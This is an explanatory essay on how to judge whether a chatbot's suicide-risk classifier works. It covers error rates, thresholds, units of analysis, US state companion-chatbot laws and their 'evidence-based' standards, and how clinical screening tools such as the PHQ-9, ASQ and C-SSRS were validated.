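# What counts as evidence that a chatbot's risk classifier works

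## What a risk classifier does and how its errors are counted

A risk classifier is software that a chatbot's provider runs on conversations to identify users who may be in danger, above all from suicide or self-harm. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further support could help. Providers differ in which condition, or risk state, they try to detect. Most often it is suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. It can also be intent to self-harm or signs of psychosis.

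OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that only about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is still many people on a service of ChatGPT's size, and several US states now require chatbot companies to detect them.

### From text to flag

A user who has been getting help with a cover letter might write that nobody would notice if he were gone. The classifier may receive only that sentence or the whole conversation so far. The sentence could be a complaint about the job market, but an earlier message about giving away his dog would change its meaning. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sword Health system whose classifier reads each new message together with everything before it. Context can also come from earlier conversations.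 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs into later conversations and that the company keeps for a limited time.

A risk classifier reads a text and gives it a score. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free classifier that outside developers can run on their own products. It returns a score for each category of harmful content, including three for self-harm: the topic in general, intent, and instructions. A threshold then turns each score into a yes or no. In OpenAI's sample output, a score of 0.95 for hate counts as a yes and a score of 0.08 for self-harm counts as a no. A score of 0.95 can be read as a 95% probability only if someone has checked that 95 of 100 texts with that score are true cases.

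Some systems check flagged messages a second time before acting on them. Areias and colleagues pass every flagged message to a larger language model, which rules out figures of speech, exaggeration and accounts of past events with no sign of present danger.

What a flag sets off depends on the product:

- On Claude.ai it brings up a banner with crisis helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner then stays away for about two hours, so a second flag within that time changes nothing on the user's screen.
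- It can move the conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that signs of acute distress would soon send some conversations to a slower model that reasons at more length before it answers.
- It can bring in people. Under OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small trained team reviews a flagged teenager's situation and alerts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends this to adults who have named a friend or relative. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, reviewers then look at the case, ideally within an hour, and the contact receives a short message without any of the chat.

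An unneeded banner costs the user one click. An unneeded alert to a parent discloses something private, and nobody can take it back.

### Inferring and asking

Clinicians usually look for suicide risk with a questionnaire that puts the same questions to everyone. A classifier infers a user's state from whatever they happen to write, so it can miss a user in despair who only asks for a recipe. A reader can see when someone has skipped a question on a questionnaire, but can't tell from a chat log that never mentions suicide whether the user is well or hiding something.

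People can lie on a questionnaire and may tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else, so asking users about risk is not better in every way than classifying what they write. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. The two methods can also be combined. When the signals are ambiguous, the system of Areias and colleagues instructs the chatbot to ask the user before it escalates.

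### The classifier and the chatbot's own reply

The chatbot is itself trained to respond to distress. It may offer a helpline number whether or not the classifier has flagged anything, and each can catch cases that the other misses.

The clearest figures come from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Most of the researchers were employees of the company. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of human raters, marked possible cases of suicidal ideation or self-injury. Psychologists read the conversations that the judge had marked but Ash's classifier had not flagged, and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and its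 urgency. When later messages contained only the code, the classifier did not flag them, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered help.

Conversely, the classifier may put up a banner while Ash's chatbot keeps talking calmly about a suicidal period years ago. Chatbots can also fail outright. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long conversations. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which simulated conversations with teenagers, chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, even with instructions written for teenage users.

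An end-to-end failure is a case in which neither the classifier nor the chatbot gave the intended help. Stamatis and colleagues found three, all involving self-injury without suicidal intent. The failure rate depends on the denominator. The study reports 0.38%, based on the 800 conversations that the judge had marked. The same three cases are 3.8% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed and 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations.

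A good result for the chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. Anthropic reports in a post that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages with clear risk, but the post gives no error rate for the classifier behind the banner.

### The error table

Counting errors requires an independent judgment of which cases are real, called the reference standard. Medical writers used to call it the "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that many now avoid the phrase because the standard itself may be wrong.

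Suppose clinicians read 10,000 conversations and find suicidal ideation in 100 of them, and a classifier scores the same conversations. All the numbers here are invented.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of conversations that are true cases (here 100 of 10,000, or 1%). *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The other 20 are misses, or false negatives. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (9,702 of 9,900, or 98%). The other 198 are false alarms, or false positives. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 278, or 29%). Engineers usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision".

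Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, while PPV uses both. PPV therefore changes with prevalence, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes, and when true cases are rare, even a classifier with high specificity can raise mostly false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all conversations that a classifier gets right, is close to useless here. The classifier in this example is 97.8% accurate, but software that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

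Stamatis and colleagues used real conversations to fill in such a table for their LLM judge, not for the classifier that triggers Ash's banner. Clinicians who could not see the software's output read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six cases. The judge had flagged all six, plus five other conversations, so its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its PPV 55%. With only six true cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

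### Messages, conversations and users

The unit of analysis is what counts as one case. In the invented table, it is a conversation. If it had been a message, or a user over a month, every figure in the table would have been different.

Areias and colleagues scored one system on one set of simulated conversations in two ways:

| Unit of analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.92 | 0.85 |
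| Turn (one user message and its reply) | 0.57 | 0.96 |

If a single flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation, the system can miss four out of five risky turns and still classify the conversation correctly, which raises sensitivity. But the same rule makes false alarms more likely in safe conversations, because each turn is another chance for one. If 1% of harmless messages set off a flag at random, a harmless conversation of 14 messages, about the average length in the study, would go unflagged only 87% of the time.

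Which row matters depends on the action a flag triggers. If reviewers will read the whole transcript, a flag anywhere in it may be enough. A banner has to appear while the user is still there, so timing matters. The system's first flag came an average of 1.9 turns after the first turn in which the psychologists saw risk, though the median delay was zero. An alert to a parent is about a person, so errors should be counted per user, but Areias and colleagues did not follow risk across a user's repeated conversations.

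The unit also determines what the software can detect. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that most tests of chatbots put the distress into a single message, but a model that responds well to such a message may not respond to the same distress when it emerges gradually.

Base rates also depend on what is counted. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its figure for messages is 0.05%, but that also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Because the two figures differ in definition as well as unit, one can't be converted into the other.

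### Moving the threshold

The provider chooses the threshold, and can change it without touching the classifier. In the invented example, suppose the 80% sensitivity belongs to a threshold of 0.5:

| Threshold | True cases flagged | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 95% | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 80% | 98% | 29% |
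| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50% | 99.8% | 71% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 15 more people and adds 792 false alarms, about 53 for each extra person found. As *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains for medical tests, moving the threshold cannot improve both sensitivity and specificity. A published sensitivity figure is therefore nearly meaningless without the specificity at the same threshold, because a threshold of zero flags everyone and gives 100% sensitivity.

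Anthropic says it would rather show a banner to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does, and OpenAI says the same about alerts to parents. But limited time for review can be a reason to accept more misses. In the first half of the Ash audit, an LLM judge ran four times on each conversation, and one positive verdict was enough to mark it. The judge marked 576 out of 10,000 conversations. Requiring three positive verdicts would have left 258. Stamatis and colleagues adopted that stricter rule for the second half because their clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms.

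A count of flags means little without knowing the threshold. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, are suing OpenAI. According to their complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, the company's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 that scored above 90%.

A provider needs a better classifier or a second check to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Areias and colleagues added a second check that raised specificity from 0.90 to 0.98 on Aegis 2.0, a public set of human-written prompts, while sensitivity fell only from 0.89 to 0.88.

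### Three things "it works" can mean

A company that says its classifier works may mean that the classifier recognises statements of risk, that it identifies people at risk, or that using it reduces harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Agreement between the software and qualified people who read the same text is enough evidence for the claim about statements. The claim about people requires information from outside the text, such as a clinical interview or a record of what happened to the user afterwards. Showing that harm falls requires comparing users whose conversations trigger the intervention with similar users who do not receive it.

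The same flag can be correct if the classifier is meant to recognise statements about suicide and wrong if it is meant to identify people at risk. Anthropic designed its detection to cover fiction with significant themes of suicide, and also users who want advice on helping somebody else. If a novelist drafts such a scene and the banner appears, the classifier has worked as intended but has not found a person at risk. It can also miss someone who is planning suicide but writes only about train times, because there is no statement to recognise. OpenAI allows for this gap between messages and users' actual state when it warns that an alert to a trusted contact may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing, even after human review.

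The Raine case shows that a system can recognise risk without protecting the user. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's software recognised self-harm content hundreds of times. Fortune (2025) reported the family's allegation that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer in court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. The two sides disagree about the replies and the cause of death, but neither suggests that the problem was a failure to notice the word "suicide".

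Most published studies do not measure harm. Stamatis and colleagues count a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared in it, and they say they studied safety behaviour, not clinical benefit. Areias and colleagues looked beyond detection to how the chatbot responded. With their system on, the estimated chance that psychologists would judge GPT-5-chat's handling of a risky conversation appropriate rose from 63% to 89%. But the patients in those conversations were simulated, so the result does not show whether real patients would get better or worse.

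## What "evidence-based" means in the chatbot laws

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user over time. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws of New York, California and Hawaii as already in force and the other nine as taking effect in 2027. Most of these laws require companies to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis line. The statutes specify how good the detection has to be in only a phrase, which differs from state to state.

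### The wording of the statutes

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has one sentence on the subject: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. The law does not define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation".

The sentence makes more sense as a rule about the detection that leads to referrals than as a rule about the annual report. It comes at the end of the section on annual reports, not in the section that requires a crisis protocol, so a company could argue that it covers only what goes into the report. But the report contains no measurement of suicidal ideation, so on that reading the sentence would have almost no effect.

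SB 243 requires a company to refer any user who "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", but it requires evidence-based methods only for suicidal ideation. All three end-to-end failures in the Ash audit involved self-injury without suicidal intent, and the law requires no evidence that a chatbot can detect that.

Hawaii's SB 3001 uses California's phrase for the same purpose. Oregon's SB 1546 applies it to detecting ideation or intent, and Washington's HB 2225 requires only "reasonable methods". Connecticut's SB 5 refers to clinical practice. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy non-profit, Hanson describes Connecticut's standard as governing how a chatbot responds to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts.

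| Law | Standard | What the standard applies to | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | "evidence-based methods" | measuring suicidal ideation | now |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | "evidence-based methods" | measuring suicidal ideation | now |
| Oregon SB 1546 | "evidence-based methods" | detecting suicidal ideation or intent | 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | "evidence-based" method, which draft rules define | measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm | 2027 |
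| Washington HB 2225 | "reasonable methods" | detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm | 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | "clinical best practices and expertise" | responding to suicidal ideation or self-harm | 2027 |

In these laws, "detecting" means deciding whether a particular user or conversation is a case. "Measuring" could mean that too, or it could mean grading how severe one person's suicidal thoughts are, or estimating how common such thoughts are among all users. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users is an estimate of how common they are. A company could produce such a figure by a sound method even if its classifier missed most of the people included in the estimate.

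Oregon's term "intent" requires more than California's wording. Someone can write about wanting to be dead without intending to act, and the text often doesn't show whether they intend to. A claim to detect intent is therefore more about the person than the statement, and it needs evidence from outside the chat.

"Reasonable methods" is probably the easiest of these standards to meet. A company could try to show that its method was reasonable by pointing to what its competitors do, even if none of them had tested their methods. "Evidence-based" at least implies that someone has tested the method.

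### What a count of referrals leaves out

Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to send a yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include the number of crisis referral notifications issued in the previous calendar year, the company's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and its protocols for keeping the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions. The office then posts data from the reports online.

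The report may include "only" this information. A company that had measured its classifier's sensitivity would have to publish the result elsewhere, and readers of the report couldn't tell if a company had never measured it. Hanson notes that most of the laws with suicide protocols have a similar reporting duty, typically to send aggregate referral data to a state agency or post it on the company's website.

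Readers can learn little about a classifier from such a count. The invented classifier from the error table flagged 278 of 10,000 conversations and found 80 of the 100 true cases. If every flag brought up a helpline number, the company would report 278 referrals. A company whose classifier also flagged 278 conversations but found only 10 of the true cases would report the same number. With the same users, the first company's count would rise to 1,085 if it lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, and fall to 70 if it raised the threshold to 0.8.

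The count also depends on design choices unrelated to detection. Anthropic's banner pauses after each appearance, so a user who writes about suicide all evening generates fewer notifications than they would on a service without that pause. SB 243 also doesn't define "notification", so it's unclear whether a helpline number in the chatbot's own reply counts or only a separate banner does. Ash's chatbot gave crisis resources in most of the cases its classifier missed, and whether such cases enter the total depends on that definition.

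Hanson argues that companies will struggle to produce accurate reports because language models miss passive suicidal thoughts. I think this is true of a report on how many users were at risk, but California requires companies to report how many notifications they sent, which they can count accurately.

 

### Colorado's draft definition

Colorado is the state that has tried to spell out the standard. Its Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires an annual report to the attorney general. Besides referral counts and protocols, the report must contain any metrics the attorney general considers "necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of a company's safeguards. The act does not require the attorney general to write rules, but according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it chose to write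 them so that companies would know their duties, including what to put in the report.

The office filed a first draft on August 11, 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. For measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm, it defines an evidence-based method as one "validated through empirical research, scientifically tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity, and specificity". It then gives four examples:

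- the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour
- item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), the one question on a depression questionnaire that concerns thoughts of death or self-harm
- the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), a short screening questionnaire
- SAFE-T, a framework that guides a clinician through an assessment

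This August wording may not be final. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* said from the start that comments could lead to significant changes. The office then issued an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

The definition is an improvement on California's law, which has none. It names specificity as well as sensitivity, so a company has to count its false alarms too. But it sets no minimum for either. A classifier that catches 30% of true cases has been "tested for sensitivity" once that rate has been measured. The word "validated" presumably excludes some results, but the draft gives no way to tell which.

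The definition also doesn't specify what data the tests must use or what counts as one case. Areias and colleagues' system had a much higher sensitivity per conversation than per turn, and a company with similar results could truthfully report either figure.

All four examples assess a person from their answers to questions someone has chosen, but a risk classifier reads whatever the user happened to write. The list is open-ended, so a classifier with its own test results could qualify, but a cautious company will want to use a method that the state has named. It could have the chatbot ask users the ASQ questions, but it would still need a way to decide which users to ask. Or it could have reviewers or an LLM judge sort transcripts into the severity levels of the C-SSRS. The evidence for the C-SSRS doesn't cover that use, because the studies behind it (the subject of the next section) tested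 people's answers to set questions.

SAFE-T fits the definition worst. It guides a clinician's judgment and is not a scored test, so it is unclear whose sensitivity and specificity a company would cite.

### One term, three jobs

Part of the difficulty is that the draft uses "Evidence-Based Method" for several purposes. A company uses such a method to measure suicidal ideation. The draft also defines "severe" crisis indicators as signs of a heightened risk that such a method has assessed. The C-SSRS suits that second purpose well because it was built to grade severity.

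The third use is in the annual report, where a company must state its "referral accuracy", the share of its crisis referrals that went to users who showed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm, "as identified under an Evidence-Based Method". This is positive predictive value, with the evidence-based method as the reference standard.

That wording doesn't require the reference standard to be independent of the classifier. If a company's classifier qualifies as an evidence-based method, every message it flags involves suicidal ideation "as identified under" that method, and the company can report a referral accuracy of 100%. The figure is informative only if a second method, such as review by clinicians who can't see the classifier's output, is used to determine which referrals were correct.

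With an independent check, the Colorado report would be much more informative than California's. The draft also requires the total number of conversations in the period. For the invented classifier, the report would list 278 referrals, 10,000 conversations and a referral accuracy of 29%. Assuming one referral per conversation, the state could calculate that about 80 referrals were correct and about 198 were false alarms.

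It still could not work out the misses. The table shows what the same three reported figures would imply for different numbers of missed cases:

| Missed cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 80% | 98.0% |
| 500 | 14% | 97.9% |

Specificity barely changes, because 500 conversations are few compared with the nearly 10,000 that are not true cases, but sensitivity could be almost anything. The state could therefore estimate how often the classifier wrongly flags people who are well, but not how often it misses people in danger.

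The draft requires a company to describe how it "identifies, measures, and addresses" failures, including failures to detect a case, and to report the efficacy and reliability metrics it uses, with their values over time. But each company chooses its own metrics. One could report sensitivity on a random sample of real conversations, while another reports the share of test prompts that its chatbot answered well, and the two results could not be compared.

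The same draft is stricter about age estimation than about suicide detection. An age-estimation method must be "reasonably effective" at identifying minors, and its tests must show accuracy in line with industry rates. Companies must also report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse. These figures include only the mistakes that companies discover, but they cover both kinds of error, while for suicide detection the draft requires a number for only one kind.

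Under the draft, the attorney general may ask a company for records or a demonstration to verify any part of its report, and the company has 30 days to comply. The timetable needs work because the first report is due by July 1, 2027, but is supposed to cover calendar year 2027, which will be only half over by then.

### What businesses and consumer groups wanted

Before drafting the rules, the attorney general asked the public which metrics would be misleading signs of effectiveness. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which the privacy group filed jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, objected that the public has to rely on self-reported numbers, which AI companies may manipulate. The groups asked for public reports that are as quantitative and consistent as possible. But they did not name a misleading metric, and they cited California's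 report, with its referral count, as an example of accountability that protects users' privacy.

EPIC and its partners also objected to the act's exemptions for chatbots used in health care. If those exemptions cover mental-health chatbots such as Ash, companies would not have to report on detection in some of the products where researchers have studied it most closely.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, responded to the August draft in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber called the reporting requirements extensive, giving referral accuracy as one example, and asked the state to scale them to a company's size. It also complained that the verification power would expose companies to continual audits. It did not object to the definition of an evidence-based method, perhaps because a definition without minimum values places little burden on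 companies.

The request about size has some statistical merit. A small service may have only a few true cases in its sample, as the Ash audit did, which leaves the estimate of its classifier's sensitivity very uncertain. If the company reported that estimate every year, the figures would mostly reflect chance. This is a reason to let small companies pool their data or share a test, but a weak reason to exempt them, since their users are in no less danger.

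Parents of children harmed by chatbots and social media want a stronger law. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that they object to open terms such as "reasonable measures", which the act uses elsewhere for preventing harm. Business groups, by contrast, raised concerns at the October hearing about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

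### Named tools and audits in California

California's hospital screening law, section 1259.6 of the Health and Safety Code, by contrast, refers to specific screening tools, so hospitals don't have to decide what counts as evidence. This is practical because hospital staff can ask patients a tool's questions in person.

A chatbot law that copied this approach would have the same problem as Colorado's examples, because the state would be naming questionnaires for companies that mostly read free text. The state could name a particular classifier instead. But while a questionnaire's wording stays fixed, a provider can retrain a classifier or change its threshold at any time, and the evidence for the old version might not hold for the new one.

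California has since added an audit duty through SB 1119, which became law in September 2026. An audit can in principle reveal cases the classifier missed, which a referral count does not show, because an auditor with access to the data can have clinicians read conversations that were not flagged. An auditor who looks only at written protocols, or only at flagged conversations, will learn nothing about sensitivity. The value of the duty therefore depends on what auditors ask for, which a later section sets out.

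### Enforcement and private lawsuits

State attorneys general enforce most of these laws. Hanson lists California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington among the states that also let private individuals sue.

Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations when a company's method lacks evidence. There could be one violation for the whole service or one for every user whose messages the classifier processed, and on a large service those counts would differ enormously.

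A plaintiff also has to connect the injury to the violation. If a user wrote about suicide and got no referral, the family could show that the company had no evidence for its classifier, but they might also have to show that an evidence-based method would have caught the messages. That argument is about sensitivity, and the annual reports contain no figure for it. The phrase "evidence-based" might not matter at all in a case like the Raines', because their complaint alleges that the software flagged hundreds of messages.

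Lawsuits may also push companies toward more false alarms. A missed case can end in a death and a claim for damages, whereas a user who sees an unneeded banner has little to sue over. A company that fears litigation therefore has a reason to lower its classifier's threshold. An "evidence-based" requirement does not prevent this unless the evidence has to include specificity, as in Colorado's draft.

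In a cover letter to the October draft, the Colorado attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that such a statement isn't binding and leaves those words undefined. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Companies can't tell from the letter whether running an untested classifier would be egregious.

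### The case for leaving the standard open

Hanson makes the fullest published case that the mandate requires more than the science can yet support. Outside strict clinical settings, Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate method for predicting whether someone intends to self-harm or die by suicide. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them brief surveys throughout the day, but both approaches depend on what people choose to report, and there is little agreement on which signals predict risk best.

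Hanson also points to pilot studies in which language models handled explicit statements well but passive ones inconsistently. One chatbot was told, "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." It treated the remark as philosophical and offered no crisis resources.

The first of these objections is much stronger against Oregon's law, which refers to "intent", than against California's, whose referral duty begins when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts. Recognising what a person has written is much easier than predicting what they will do. Companies can already gather evidence on how well their classifiers recognise such statements, as the Ash audit did for its LLM judge. The example of the passive remark supports a different conclusion from Hanson's, because if models miss indirect statements, there is more reason to require companies to measure how often they do.

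Privacy law is a more serious obstacle. A classifier that infers a user's mental state creates health data, and Hanson notes that Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law heavily restrict such data. Removing the 18 identifiers listed in federal health-privacy rules can also remove context that a model needs, but keeping that context makes it easier to identify the writer. Vermont's H 814 requires consent that users can withdraw, so the people most relevant to a test may be missing from it.

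These restrictions affect what evidence a company can collect. To count the cases a classifier misses, someone has to read conversations it did not flag, and nearly all of those belong to users who are in no danger and have no reason to expect anyone to read them. Colorado's draft keeps personal information out of the annual report, but that does not help a company collect the data behind the report.

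A minimum sensitivity written into law would also do little in practice unless the law specified the test. A company could meet the minimum by choosing easy test conversations, or by lowering its classifier's threshold and accepting many more false alarms.

An open standard also has drawbacks, because each company decides what its evidence has to show, and the public finds out whether that evidence was enough when somebody sues. Hanson wants legislators to clarify safe harbours, the conditions that protect a company from liability, and to consider systems in which human reviewers look at cases the software may miss.

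For age-estimation tools, EPIC and its partners pointed to another route, the Federal Trade Commission's process for approving ways to get a parent's consent online. The federal rule lists accepted methods, anyone can submit a new one, and the commission decides after public comment. This process could be adapted to suicide detection. The list can change as the technology does, and each approval can rest on published evidence. But the commission can test a consent method against a plain fact, whether the person giving consent is the child's parent. A regulator approving suicide classifiers would first have to decide who judges which conversations are true cases.

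## How clinical suicide screening tools were validated

Three of the four methods named in Colorado's draft rules use fixed questions: the C-SSRS, the ASQ and item 9 of the PHQ-9. Researchers can compare people's answers with another assessment made at about the same time, which measures *concurrent validity*, or check how well the answers predict who later attempts suicide or dies by it, which measures *predictive validity*. A tool can do well on one test and badly on the other, because many people with suicidal thoughts never act on them and some people who die by suicide never reported any.

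### Item 9 of the PHQ-9

The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, often at a family doctor's practice. In item 9, patients report how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The answers run from "not at all" to "nearly every day", and researchers usually count anything above "not at all" as positive. A positive answer doesn't show whether the patient thought about dying or about self-harm.

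In *Patient Health Questionnaire Depression Scale as a Suicide Screening Instrument*, Uebelacker, German and colleagues (2011) compared the questionnaire's suicide item with a structured interview in 166 patients at two primary care clinics in Rhode Island and Massachusetts. The interview took place an average of about nine days after the questionnaire and covered thoughts of death, suicidal ideation, plans and attempts. Every patient had already scored high for depression on the full questionnaire, so the results may not apply to people in general.

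The interviewers identified 58 patients with some degree of suicidality, and item 9 had flagged 40 of them, a sensitivity of 69%. Its specificity was 84%. The counts imply 95% confidence intervals of about 56% to 79% for sensitivity and 76% to 90% for specificity. Two of the seven patients who told the interviewer about a specific plan had answered "not at all" on the form.

Some patients answered the questionnaire and the interviewer differently. The interview asked about a month instead of two weeks, and a few patients may have changed before the interview, though the length of the delay made no significant difference to the results. Uebelacker and colleagues also point out that the interview depends on what patients choose to disclose, which limits how accurate any questionnaire can appear when compared with it.

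### The ASQ

The US National Institute of Mental Health's *ASQ Information Sheet* sets out four yes-or-no questions for hospital staff without psychiatric training to ask patients. Staff ask whether, in the past few weeks, the patient has wished to be dead or felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead. They also ask whether the patient has had thoughts of suicide in the past week and whether they have ever attempted suicide. The result is positive if the patient answers "yes" to any question or refuses to answer.

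The development study, *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (2012), tested 17 candidate questions on 524 patients aged 10 to 21 in three paediatric emergency departments. The same patients then filled in the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire, a longer form that served as the reference standard. The four questions whose answers together best matched its results became the ASQ.

These results probably overstate accuracy somewhat. The researchers chose the best questions and measured their accuracy on the same patients, so some of that accuracy may be due to chance. The reference standard was another questionnaire, so a teenager who hid suicidal thoughts on both would count as a correct negative.

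Later studies avoided the first problem by testing the finished set of questions on new patients. Horowitz, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions for Adult Medical Inpatients*, used the adult version of the longer questionnaire as their reference standard. *Validation of the ask suicide-screening questions (ASQ) with youth* covers young people in outpatient clinics. *Urdu-Language Translation and Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Tool* compares a translated version with clinicians' assessments, which also avoids the second problem.

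| Patients | True cases | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 524 emergency patients aged 10 to 21 | 98 | 96.9% (91.3–99.4) | 87.6% (84.0–90.5) |
| 727 adult hospital inpatients | 35 | 100% (90–100) | 89% (86–91) |
| 180 young primary care patients | 7 | 100% (59–100) | 87.9% (82.0–92.3) |
| 300 patients, Urdu version | 69 | 94.2% (85.8–98.4) | 73.9% (67.7–79.5) |

The ASQ's 100% sensitivity in primary care is based on only seven true cases. It flagged 28 of the 180 patients, including all seven true cases, so three out of four positive results were false alarms even though its specificity was 88%.

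Researchers in this field do not assume that a result in one group holds for another. They studied the Urdu version separately although the questions were the same, and its specificity was much lower. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, a 2026 study in an American Indian health service, warns that nobody has validated the ASQ in American Indian and Alaska Native populations.

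Two validated tools can also disagree about the same person. In *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth*, a study of young people with diabetes, item 9 flagged only 19 of the 34 patients who screened positive on the ASQ. Most of the gap came from the ASQ's question about past attempts, since item 9 asks only about the last two weeks. When that question was excluded from the ASQ, item 9's sensitivity among patients with type 1 diabetes rose from 60% to 92%. A company that says its classifier is as good as a validated tool therefore has to name the tool and the risk state it detects.

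### The C-SSRS

The C-SSRS has a full version and a shorter screener. Its developers built it to separate suicidal thoughts from suicidal behaviour and to grade the thoughts on five levels, from a wish to be dead to a plan and the intention to act on it.

The screener begins with two questions, one about wishing to be dead and one about thoughts of killing oneself. Patients who say yes to the second then answer questions about method, intention and plan. All patients answer a final question about anything they have done or prepared to do to end their life.

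Studies differ in what they count as a positive screen. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a systematic review, found that most studies count any recent suicidal thoughts or an attempt, but one left out passive thoughts. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is stricter and requires a method, an intention, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour, according to *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening*. A patient who has thought about killing herself but not about how would be positive in most of the paediatric studies and negative at Veterans Affairs. Reporting that a study used the C-SSRS is therefore incomplete without the definition of a positive result, just as a sensitivity figure is incomplete without the threshold.

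The developers published the first validation of the full scale in 2011, with data from three studies. The participants were 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, 312 adolescents in a drug trial for depression, and 237 adults in psychiatric emergency care. Among the adults, the scale identified past suicide attempts with 100% sensitivity and specificity, compared with another interview form about the same attempts. But the same interviewers filled in both forms, so they knew the answer to one when they completed the other. The developers also warned that too few attempts occurred during the two follow-up studies for precise estimates.

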